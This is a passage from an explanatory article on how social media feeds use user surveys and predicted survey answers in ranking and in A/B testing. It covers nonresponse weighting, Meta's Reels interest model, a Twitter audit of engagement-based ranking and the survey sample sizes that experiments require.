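This is hard to rule out, since a strong opinion about a video is a reason to answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues say they would ideally make everyone respond. A company can approximate that by offering a random sample of people who ignored the survey a payment to answer it, then comparing their ratings with the weighted estimate. Weighting also can't represent people who never answer, because they have no answers to weight.

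Even with accurate response rates, large weights make an estimate unstable. In the first example, 16 casual viewers carry 80% of the total weight. If two of them had pressed 5 instead of 3, the estimate for all 1,000 viewers would have risen by 0.2. The 36 weighted answers are about as informative as 24 unweighted ones.

Companies therefore cap the weights. Christakopoulou and colleagues set the maximum weight at the inverse of the 25th-percentile response rate and the minimum at the inverse of the 75th-percentile rate. They acknowledge that this leaves some bias. If the service capped its weights at 30, its estimate would be 3.44, which is still too high but depends less on a few people.

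The correction reduced Google's prediction errors for people unlikely to answer, without increasing them for people likely to. That test could use only the ratings of people who did answer, so it couldn't measure errors for those who didn't. A live A/B test gave better evidence. The team placed users in random buckets and sorted the buckets by response rate. Unsatisfying engagement fell overall, and it fell most in the buckets with the lowest response rates. It rose slightly in the buckets with the highest rates, between 2.6% and 4.8%. One would expect this pattern if the old model had been tuned to the people who answer most. But the team doesn't define "unsatisfying", and if the measure came from surveys, it also had a nonresponse problem.

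### Predicting the missing answers

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao, Lichan Hong and colleagues at Google, describes one such model at YouTube. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a deep neural network predicted survey responses, and YouTube used the predictions in ranking alongside its other objectives. In 2021, Goodrow described a model trained on the answers YouTube received to predict "potential survey responses for everyone".

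A model with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise a few thousand answers without learning anything that applies to new ones. Christakopoulou and colleagues give this as a reason for caution with large architectures. Meta avoids the problem by starting from its main ranking model, which has already learned from billions of clicks and viewings. A small model takes the main model's predictions as inputs, so it only has to learn how a predicted like or long viewing time relates to a survey answer. The version in *Retentive Relevance* is a logistic regression, a very simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

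The company also has to decide what the model should predict. Many companies reduce a five-point scale to yes or no, which removes some of the noise caused by people using the scale differently. Bakhshi and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as yes, counted 1 and 2 as no, and discarded the 3s, because including them made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. But a model trained this way never learns to recognize neutral reactions. Suppose that, of 100 videos it marks as good, 64 get a positive answer, 16 a negative one and 20 a neutral one. The model is right 80% of the time if the neutral answers are left out, but only 64% if they are included.

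The cut-off for a yes deserves as much thought as the wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said it was hard to get anything but 4s and 5s on a five-point scale. If 90% of answers are a 4 or a 5 and both count as a yes, a model can be right 90% of the time by always predicting yes. This is why some surveys, including one of YouTube's, have offered mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

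To test the model, the company compares its predictions with answers kept out of training. One overall figure isn't enough, because several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model performed differently for different users or on different content, such as cats and politics. If the company finds an area where the model does poorly, it can send more surveys there, but it then has to give the extra answers less weight so that they don't dominate the average.

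### Adding the prediction to the value formula

In the first section's example, a post that attracted clicks scored 0.4 and ranked below one that attracted comments, which scored 0.5. Suppose the survey model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the first post worth her time and a 30% chance for the second.

| Weight on the survey prediction | Post with more clicks | Post with more comments | Ranks higher |
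|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | More comments |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | More comments |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | More clicks |

The order flips once the weight passes 0.25. Below that, surveys don't change the order for this user, though the company can truthfully say that it uses them in ranking. Companies rarely publish the weight, so an announcement that a feed "uses" survey answers doesn't show how much they matter.

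TikTok's version uses the same sum, but its model predicts complaints. One of its surveys asks whether people liked a recent video, and another asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. The model estimates the chance of each negative answer, and the ranking system multiplies each estimate by its own weight and adds it to the scores for likes, follows and other actions. The weights on complaints would have to be negative to push a video down. Yu and colleagues report that launching the model reduced reports by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey respondents calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The falls in reports and dislikes are more convincing because the model was trained on survey answers, not on reports or dislikes.

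Bakhshi and colleagues used the survey prediction more cautiously, changing a video's score only when the model was fairly sure. Their survey asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". With *p* as the predicted chance of a positive answer, the rule is:

- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus *α*
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract *β* × (0.38 − *p*)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

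The upper threshold is set so that 80% of the videos above it would actually get a positive answer, and the lower so that 60% of the videos below it would actually get a negative one. Suppose a video's ordinary score is 0.50, *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.2. The score rises to 0.55 if *p* is 0.80, stays at 0.50 if *p* is 0.60, and drops to 0.464 if *p* is 0.20.

In a 14-day A/B test, this rule raised sessions per user by 0.030%, or about one extra session in every 3,300, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helps retention, although several platforms had told them privately that it could. The Meta test provides some public evidence, but the gain is tiny and the test lasted only two weeks.

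*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes training the ranking function directly on both plentiful behavioural data and sparse questionnaire answers. A company that did this would no longer have a separate survey weight for its staff to inspect and adjust.

### Meta's interest survey for Reels

The most detailed public account of a survey model in a large feed concerns Facebook Reels. In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model. The research behind it, by Mengxi Lv, Drew Hogg and colleagues, dates from 2025, with an abstract in ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*. Facebook had previously inferred people's interests from their engagement with predefined clusters of content. Lv and colleagues explain that such rules easily create a feedback loop. A person who sees many cooking videos will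 engage with some, and the system then treats cooking as a strong interest and shows more.

Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the person has just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse bias, and converts them to yes or no. The UTIS model predicts the probability that a video satisfies a person, using the main ranking model's predictions and features describing the user's behaviour, the video and the user's interests.

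When the system narrows the catalogue to a shortlist, Meta uses this probability to update its estimate of each user's interests. It also trains the shortlisting models to imitate UTIS. At the end of ranking, the probability goes into the value formula, which gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moves those with low predicted interest down. The earlier use may matter more, because a boost can't help a video that never reaches the shortlist.

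Meta compared UTIS with the old rules on accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of a system's yes-or-no predictions that were right. Precision is the share of videos predicted to match that did match, and recall is the share of actual matches that the system found.

| Measure | Old rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

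Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but the first figure is the old precision and the second is the new accuracy. Precision rose by 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12.

The figures in both columns imply that people said yes to about 39% of the surveyed videos, or about 393 out of every 1,000. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rules picked about 369, of which about 178 were real matches, while UTIS picked about 411, of which about 260 were. The old rules were a weak baseline. Predicting "no match" for every video would have been about 61% accurate, slightly better than the old rules, though useless for finding anything to recommend. UTIS clearly beats both, but more than a third of the videos it picks are not real matches.

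Meta then ran A/B tests with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and content rule violations fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention and more niche content, but gives no figure for either. If the 5.4% is a relative change and "high" means the same as a yes, matches would have risen from about 39 to 41 in every 100 videos.

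Meta is reporting on its own product, and it doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test. The rise in ratings shows that the system got better at what it was trained to do, finding videos that people will say match their interests. The engagement figure is an independent check on that, but it is surprisingly large compared with the *Retentive Relevance* test, where the like rate rose by 0.17%. Meta doesn't say what "total engagement" includes.

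The survey is also an in-the-moment rating, since people answer right after the video, before they could regret how they spent the evening or try out any advice. The UTIS model therefore improves on engagement by letting people state an opinion, but it doesn't address problems that only show up later.

Even for Meta's own purposes, interest may be the wrong thing to ask about. Bakhshi and colleagues predicted whether people would come back the next day with 78.0% accuracy, using 28 days of past behaviour, the current day's activity and other data. Adding people's answers to the interest question raised accuracy to 78.2%, and adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. Adding answers to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%.

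This doesn't contradict Meta's report that UTIS improved retention, because a question can fail to identify who will return and still lead to a ranking that brings more people back. It also doesn't make the question about returning a better measure of what people value, since someone who wishes she could stop opening the app may truthfully answer that she is very likely to return.

### What a correlation of 0.2 permits

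One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its models' predictions and people's actual survey answers was typically around 0.2, though better in some cases. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, which here is only about 4%.

Such a model gives little information about whether one person will like one video. It is still useful for ranking, because a feed involves thousands of choices, which only need to be right more often than chance. The table assumes that predictions and answers both follow a bell curve.

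| Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two videos | Average answer for the top tenth by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No better than average |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.35 standard deviations above average |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.70 above |
| 1 | 100% | 1.75 above |

If ratings typically vary by about one star, a feed built from the top tenth would average about a third of a star more than a random one. That would be a large gain, since companies celebrate feed improvements of a fraction of a percent.

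The 0.2 correlation also understates the model's accuracy somewhat, because people's answers are noisy. A person may rate a video 3 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, and no model can predict that change. If people's answers to the same question, asked twice, correlated at 0.5, a model that correlates at 0.2 with a single answer would correlate at about 0.28 with people's stable opinions.

The counts for Reels imply a correlation of about 0.41 between UTIS's yes-or-no predictions and people's answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rules. So UTIS may predict people's answers much better than the typical model does. But Meta doesn't say what cutoff it used between yes and no, or whether it dropped the middle answers as Bakhshi and colleagues did, which would have made the test easier.

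### How ranking exploits a model's mistakes

Average accuracy can be a poor guide to how a model performs once its scores determine what people see. A feed shows only the top-ranked videos, and a video can rank there because it is good or because its predicted score is too high.

Suppose a service has 1,000 candidate videos. For each of 900 videos on familiar subjects, the model correctly predicts that 60% of viewers would find it worth their time. The other 100 are on subjects about which the service has few survey answers, and the true figure for each is 50%. The model gets 80 of these right, but predicts 80% for ten and 20% for the other ten. The model is right about 980 of the 1,000 videos, but if the service shows the ten with the highest predictions, it shows the ten that the model overrates, and only half of viewers find them worth their time. For ten videos picked at random, the figure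 would be 59% on average.

The more weight a company gives the prediction, the more of these mistakes reach the top of the ranking. With a small weight, the other terms in the formula can outweigh an implausible prediction. Meta's modest boost and the neutral zone in *Retentive Relevance* both limit the damage in this way, but they also use less of the information in the surveys.

Creators can add to the problem without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose most videos with quiet piano music happen to be good lessons, and 80% of viewers say they were worth the time. The model learns to favour piano music, those videos do well, and other creators copy the sound. If 9,000 poor imitations join 1,000 good lessons, and 30% of viewers say the imitations were worth the time, the true figure for the whole group drops to 35%. The model will keep predicting 80% until the company retrains it on new answers.

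New survey answers correct overrated videos much better than underrated ones. An overrated video gets shown widely, people rate it badly, and the next version of the model learns from those ratings. An underrated one, like the ten that the model put at 20%, ranks so low that almost nobody sees it, so it gets no survey answers and the model has no new data to correct its estimate. To find such videos, a company has to show users a small random selection of low-ranked items, most of which will be as dull as predicted.

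## What changes when feeds are ranked by stated preferences

Facebook, TikTok and YouTube rank posts with formulas that combine predicted survey answers with many engagement terms, so their feeds are little evidence of what people would see if survey answers alone decided the order. Researchers can study this without a company's help by collecting the posts a platform would have shown someone, asking that person about each one, and comparing the platform's order with the order the answers imply.

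### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They used CloudResearch Connect, a site for paid online tasks, to recruit American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page behind an overlay while it copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

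The engagement timeline is the ten tweets the algorithm picked, and the chronological timeline is the ten newest. Someone who follows angry commentators will find angry tweets in both, so comparing the two separates the algorithm's influence from the person's choice of whom to follow.

Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two timelines shuffled together. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they rated it from far left to far right, reported how it made them feel about each side, and marked whether it was hostile to the side it opposed. The last question was the "more like this" question, worded here as "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like" the one on the screen. They could answer yes, indifferent or no.

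In the supplement to their preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that people agreed to take part 2,504 times. After technical failures, dropouts and failed attention checks, 1,730 usable surveys remained from 806 people, who could each take part up to four times.

The users surveyed said they wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm only slightly more than those in a chronological timeline. With yes counted as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the average answer was 0.53 for the engagement timeline and 0.51 for the chronological one. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse, at 0.47 against 0.52. Yet it kept people on Twitter longer than the chronological feed did.

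The two timelines differed much more in tone. Milli and colleagues measure these differences in standard deviations, based on how much chronological timelines vary from person to person. The engagement timeline contained more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the opposing side (0.24). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading it (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company tests its ranking for whether people come back. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

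Even with these shifts, the feed stayed mostly calm in absolute terms. The average anger readers saw in a tweet rose from 0.35 to about 0.54 on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). About 12 in 100 tweets on the engagement timeline were hostile to the opposing side, compared with 8 or 9 on the chronological one.

### Putting the answers in charge

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They pooled each person's tweets from both timelines, scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. They describe the pool as about twenty tweets, but it was closer to 18 because the two timelines shared 2.35 tweets on average.

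They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from the score of any tweet hostile to the opposing side. Scores are whole numbers before the penalty, so it only changes the order of tweets that the person rated the same. A hostile tweet that the person wanted still scores 0.5 and ranks above a non-hostile one that left them indifferent. The table gives each timeline's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

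| | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by answers | Ranked by answers, hostility breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reader wants more tweets like these | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

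Ranking tweets by survey answers removed most of the anger and partisanship that Twitter's algorithm had added, though the resulting feed was still slightly angrier than a chronological one. Part of this improvement came from the pool of tweets being ranked, which mixed both timelines. Ten tweets drawn from it at random would have scored about halfway between the two, at roughly 0.24 for anger and 0.12 for partisanship and hostility. By this estimate, about three-fifths of the improvement came from including chronological tweets and the rest from ranking by the answers.

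The large figure in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the tweets and to measure how much people wanted them. A company would have to choose tweets using predicted answers. If its predictions correlated with real answers at around 0.2, the figure one platform gave Cunningham and colleagues, the gain would shrink to roughly a fifth. The average answer would rise from about 0.52 for the pool to about 0.59, compared with 0.89 in the simulation. However, a company can choose from thousands of tweets rather than 18, which gives even a weak model more room to find good ones.

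The tie-breaking rule worked so well because there were so many ties. An average answer of about 0.5 over 18 tweets means that people typically said yes to at least nine of them, which nearly filled the ten places and often more than filled them. Hostile and civil tweets were often tied, so the researchers could halve the hostility without showing people tweets they wanted less. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, and the same rule would reduce hostility less.

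### Fewer opponents, not fewer insults

Most of the fall in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets by the other side. Hostility fell for a similar reason, because people rejected tweets that attacked their own side but still wanted tweets that attacked their opponents. About 34% of the political tweets on the engagement timeline were hostile to the reader's opponents, compared with 33% after ranking by stated preferences. Only the tie-breaking variant cut this share substantially, to 17%.

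Suppose a left-leaning reader and a right-leaning reader could each be shown two insulting tweets, one aimed at the left and one at the right. Ranking by each reader's survey answers removes the tweet that insults their own side and keeps the other. A company tracking total hostility would count this as a success because each reader sees half as many insults, but the insults that remain are the ones they enjoy. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference in how readers felt about the two sides after seeing the engagement-based timeline or the answer-based one.

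By contrast, in research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion mainly by reflex, and would rather not when they think about it, but favour their own party quite deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect will correct the biases they have by reflex but not the ones they hold deliberately.

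Whether that counts against stated preferences depends on the purpose of the ranking. A company that wants to give people what they value can say that it did so for these readers. But a survey of readers leaves out the views of the people attacked in those tweets. A company that cares about them needs an additional rule, like the half-point penalty, and has to justify it on grounds other than what its users asked for.

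### How much the audit can bear

Participants first saw the tweets inside the survey, worked through the whole batch in about half an hour, and answered straight away, so their stated preferences weren't informed by any outcome. Nobody asked them a few days later whether a tweet had been worth reading. Milli and colleagues therefore measured the gap between behaviour and immediate opinion, and a delayed question might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

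The order of the questions may have influenced the results too. Before people said whether they wanted more tweets like the one on the screen, they had rated how angry it was and, if it was political, whether it was hostile. Somebody who has just ticked "hostile" may be less likely to ask for more. This could be a flaw, or it could be useful reflection that people don't have time for when scrolling. But a survey in a real feed would have only one question, so the answers would be less considered.

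The sample also differs from Twitter's overall user base. About 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56% identified as Democrats, compared with 43%. The sample was also limited to people willing to install the study's software for ten dollars. In addition, Twitter's feed wasn't ranked purely by engagement that month. It amplified Elon Musk's account far more than any other. Around that time, the newsletter Platformer alleged that staff had written code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied.

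The findings are stronger because Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, though the re-ranking was an exploratory addition. The results also pointed the same way when GPT-4 labeled the emotions and politics of the tweets. It is less clear that the effects last. Milli and colleagues note that researchers who took Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed in 2020 detected no significant change in how those users felt about the opposing party over periods of up to three months.

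### Replies and the values people profess

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests where part of the gap comes from. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their general values rather than particular posts. In September and October 2024, they used a browser extension to collect each person's main feed and posts from the accounts that person followed. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature.

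The researchers then checked whether the values each person ranked highly appeared most often. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that express what they care about. For the algorithm's choices among those posts, it was −0.15, meaning X was somewhat more likely to promote a post if it expressed values that the person ranked low. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

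Likes and reposts matched people's professed values fairly well, but replies did not. For Democrats, replies ran slightly against those values, probably because people often reply in order to argue. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who keep correcting posts they detest may be shown more of them.

That explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the explanation. Stated values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read, since someone can care deeply about nature but use X to follow football.

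If the explanation is right, a company could close some of the gap without surveying users, by giving replies less weight. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook went further in 2021 and stopped ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments or shares.

### Curating for somebody else

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in late 2024 and had them arrange a whole feed. The participants gave a different picture of what people want.

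After a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they had not engaged more with such posts while scrolling.

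The researchers kept only people who showed a gap, meaning they had engaged with low-quality content to which they gave one coin or none, and excluded the four who did not. The interviews are therefore evidence about how people with a gap think, not about how common the gap is. The cut-off also seems generous, because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts leaves most posts with one coin. If the researchers applied it post by post, someone with no strong preferences could have qualified.

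In the interview, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide this person's feed, then built the feed from 15 real Facebook posts, ranking some and discarding others. Afterwards, Kim and colleagues showed them the same posts ranked by how much engagement each had originally received.

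The researchers compared the two orders using rank-biased overlap. This measure calculates the share of posts the lists have in common among the first post, the first two, the first three, and so on, then averages those shares, giving the most weight to the top of the lists. If one feed begins A, B, C and the other begins C, A, D, their first posts differ, their first two have one in common, and their first three have two in common, so the shares are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. Identical lists score 1.

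The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did (*p* = 0.01). Random order ignores engagement, so people must have been pushing the most popular posts down or out. Here is what changed when they did:

- Trustworthy sources rose, as judged by two organisations that rate news outlets, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The difference was sharpest at the top of the feed.
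- Short, visual posts such as memes gave way to longer text, according to participants.
- The political slant moved from right to left, which is unsurprising when 40% of participants were Democrats and 20% Republicans.
- The mix of left-wing and right-wing sources stayed about the same.

Participants most often cited balance and accuracy as reasons for their choices. Eleven mentioned trustworthiness, while only five wanted the feed to be entertaining. Four built a feed close to the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets to trust.

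Kim and colleagues take the steady mix of sources as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. That seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, but the two groups of participants had different tasks. The Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to see. The young adults decided what someone else ought to see. They chose on behalf of characters whom the researchers had described as, for instance, open to dialogue, and from posts selected to represent both sides. People may well recommend a more balanced feed to others than they would choose for themselves.

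The comparison feed was also crude. It ranked posts by total engagement, which favors pages with millions of followers whatever a post's merits, whereas a real feed predicts what each individual will do. With 20 participants and 15 posts, the study is most useful for showing how people reason about a feed, including conflicts that a single score would hide. For example, one participant hesitated over a post they considered accurate but likely to stir up ill feeling between the parties.

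### Facebook's "good for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether a kind of post was "good for the world". Someone can enjoy an insulting post and still think it is bad for the world, so the answers could in principle reflect harm to others that answers to "do you want more like this?" leave out. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that people often answer the two sorts of question quite differently.

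According to internal documents, Facebook also meant the question to support models for demoting posts that cause unwanted negative experiences. Former employees have claimed that the company chose this wording because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that users call bad for the world is easier to defend politically than demoting posts that staff call false, even if the posts are largely the same. But if a company tries several questions and keeps the one that supports what it already planned, the answers are no longer independent evidence.

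An internal analysis in 2020 found that the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, had fewer "good for the world" answers and more "bad for the world" answers than average. One explanation is that engagement ranking spreads bad posts. Another is that any post that travels far beyond its intended audience will reach people who dislike it. The analysis compared posts after they had spread, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

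Facebook then acted on the answers by training a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world and moving those posts down in people's feeds. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article quoted in Gruber (2020), reports that in early tests people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. Facebook's executives closely watch how often people open it, a measure the company calls sessions. The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the drop. The article also describes a second experiment, so this drop was for the first version, not the one Facebook finally adopted.

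The drop in return visits is a problem for anyone hoping that visits and stated preferences will agree. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people return only if they expect to benefit, so they may have gotten less out of the feed ranked by stated preferences. Or they may often have opened the app out of a habit kept up by the sort of post they would rather not see. A drop over a short test is consistent with both explanations.

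Other live tests at Facebook went better, at least on what the company measured. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it used presses of the small X that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Survey scores then rose, including a 3.3% increase for "worth your time", and people saw 8 to 10% less of what Facebook classed as viral inflammatory content. Cunningham and colleagues describe both tests but don't report the effect on sessions for either.

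### Live feeds and simulated ones

The most dramatic improvements come from feeds that nobody used.

| Finding | Where the posts came from | Did users' feeds change? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's algorithm adds anger and barely improves on what people say they want | Real timelines, captured once | No |
| Ranking by answers cuts anger but favours one's own side | Simulation with about 18 tweets per person | No |
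| X promotes posts that run against people's professed values | Real feeds | No |
| Young adults choose more trustworthy sources than engagement ranking does | 15 posts chosen by researchers | No |
| Facebook posts with the widest reach get more "bad for the world" answers | Real feed | No |
| Demoting "bad for the world" posts reduces sessions | Live experiment | Yes |
| Predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation | Live experiment | Yes |

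Meta's later test on Reels also changed real feeds, using an interest survey. In all three live experiments, a company added predictions of people's survey answers to a ranking that kept its other terms. The Twitter simulation ranked by the answers themselves and ignored engagement. It therefore provides little evidence of how much anger a company would remove by adding a modest survey term. Similarly, the lost sessions at Facebook don't show how much use a company would lose by ranking a feed entirely by survey answers.

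An independent experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to the missing case. The researchers moved tweets that were highly hostile to political opponents down in people's Twitter feeds and found that people liked and shared as much as before. But the researchers, rather than individual users, chose hostility as the criterion. Likes and shares are also a different measure from the visits that Facebook lost.

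Even a live experiment of that kind would not show how authors respond to the ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that people learn to write what a ranking rewards, so the tweets in their pool came from authors who had spent years adapting to Twitter's algorithm. If readers' survey answers determined the order of everyone's feed, authors would start writing to get favorable answers, and some would discover that insulting the other side still gets readers to say yes.

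## Using surveys to decide which product changes to keep

A company can rank its feed partly by predicted survey answers and still judge every change to that feed by clicks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the formula that orders a feed from the measures that decide whether a team may launch a change, and from the goals the team must meet over six to twelve months, which the company usually checks against a holdout. If surveys appear only in the formula, each launch that raises clicks can weaken their influence, and nobody will notice unless the company also asks users about the result.

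Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Their paper draws on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most companies stop a test after days or weeks, although they care about how many people will be using the product in six months or a year.

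### A target, a limit or an audit

If a company uses a delayed survey as its target, it launches whichever version gets better answers. Teams then work on what users say they value, and making videos harder to leave no longer helps them. But the survey has to pick up small gains in every test, and teams under pressure will find ways to raise the score without improving the product. For example, a team could show the question only to people who finish a video, which excludes those who disliked it and left.

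If the survey is used as a limit, the company still chooses versions by usage or revenue, but drops any change that lowers the survey score by more than a set amount. This is easier to introduce because teams keep their existing goals, and the survey matters only when it conflicts with them. But a noisy survey hardly ever blocks anything. Suppose people rate their experience from 1 to 5, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the company blocks a change only when the fall in the average is statistically significant. With 1,000 answers per group, it will miss a real fall of 0.05 points about 85% of the time. It could instead launch only when the answers rule out a fall of 0.05, but then it would block about 85% of the changes that have no effect on ratings. With roughly 9,200 answers per group, each of these error rates drops to about 20%.

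An audit compares people who received a year of changes with a holdout group that did not. It can catch damage that is too small to see in any one test. If 20 launches each lower the average rating by 0.01 points and the effects add up, the product ends the year 0.2 points worse. Detecting a single 0.01-point drop would take about 230,000 answers per group, but detecting the combined 0.2-point drop takes fewer than 600. A year also gives people time to learn what the product has done for them, which a two-week test can't.

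However, the audit can't show which of the 20 launches caused the harm, and it comes after users have lived with all of them. The company also has to keep an old version running and withhold improvements from the people using it. An audit therefore works best alongside a limit on individual launches, because the limit catches large harms early and the audit catches those that build up slowly.

### How many people have to answer

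A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed in each group of an A/B test:

answers per group = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (smallest shift worth detecting)²

The 16 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. For a shift of 0.05 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, the formula gives 16 × 1.44 / 0.0025, or about 9,200 answers per group. At the 2% response rate that Google reported for its satisfaction surveys, the company has to send about 460,000 invitations to each group, or 920,000 in total. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers and invitations.

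Correcting for nonresponse further increases the number of answers needed, because weighted answers carry less information. If weighting loses a third of the information, as in the example of fans and casual viewers, the company needs about 13,800 answers and 690,000 invitations per group.

Running a separate survey for each of 10,000 tests would ask too much of users, but each user is usually in several tests at once, so one answer can count toward all of them. Suppose a company collects 50,000 answers a day from randomly chosen users, and a test puts 1% of users on each version. After two weeks, each group will have given about 7,000 answers, enough to detect a shift of just under 0.06 points. A company that surveys continuously therefore gets a rough estimate for every large test without running extra surveys. But Cunningham and colleagues conclude that only the largest platforms are likely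 to detect changes in overall satisfaction through experiments.

If users are surveyed a week after each interaction, a two-week test will have answers about only the first week's interactions when it ends, so the company has to wait longer or accept half the answers.

The new version may also change who is left to answer. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and 800 would rate it 4 while 200 would rate it 2, for an average of 3.6. A new version drives away half of the unhappy users and changes nobody's rating. The average among those who remain rises to 3.78, a gain more than three times the shift the company set out to detect. To avoid this error, the company has to contact everyone it placed in each group at the start, including people who have stopped opening the app. Even then, the sample may lean towards heavy users because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, a short test can miss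 people who don't visit while it runs.

### Why overall satisfaction seldom moves

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, a much larger change than an ordinary launch. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% in a holdout test. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new feed with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. Such measures are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions", according to another internal document.

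Answers to questions about particular posts change more readily. In 2022, Facebook tested a model trained on presses of the small X that hides a post. As the last section described, the model raised agreement that posts were "worth your time". It also raised the scores for whether posts led to useful political discussions, by 4.3%, and helped people understand political issues, by 3.9%.

Much of the difference comes from dilution. The table is based on three assumptions: a change improves a tenth of the posts in a feed by half a point each, the feed accounts for a fifth of people's opinion of the whole service, and every rating has a standard deviation of 1.2.

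| What the company asks about | Shift in the average | Answers per group | Invitations per group at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posts that changed | 0.5 | 92 | 4,600 |
| Any post in the feed | 0.05 | 9,200 | 460,000 |
| The service as a whole | 0.01 | 230,000 | 11.5 million |

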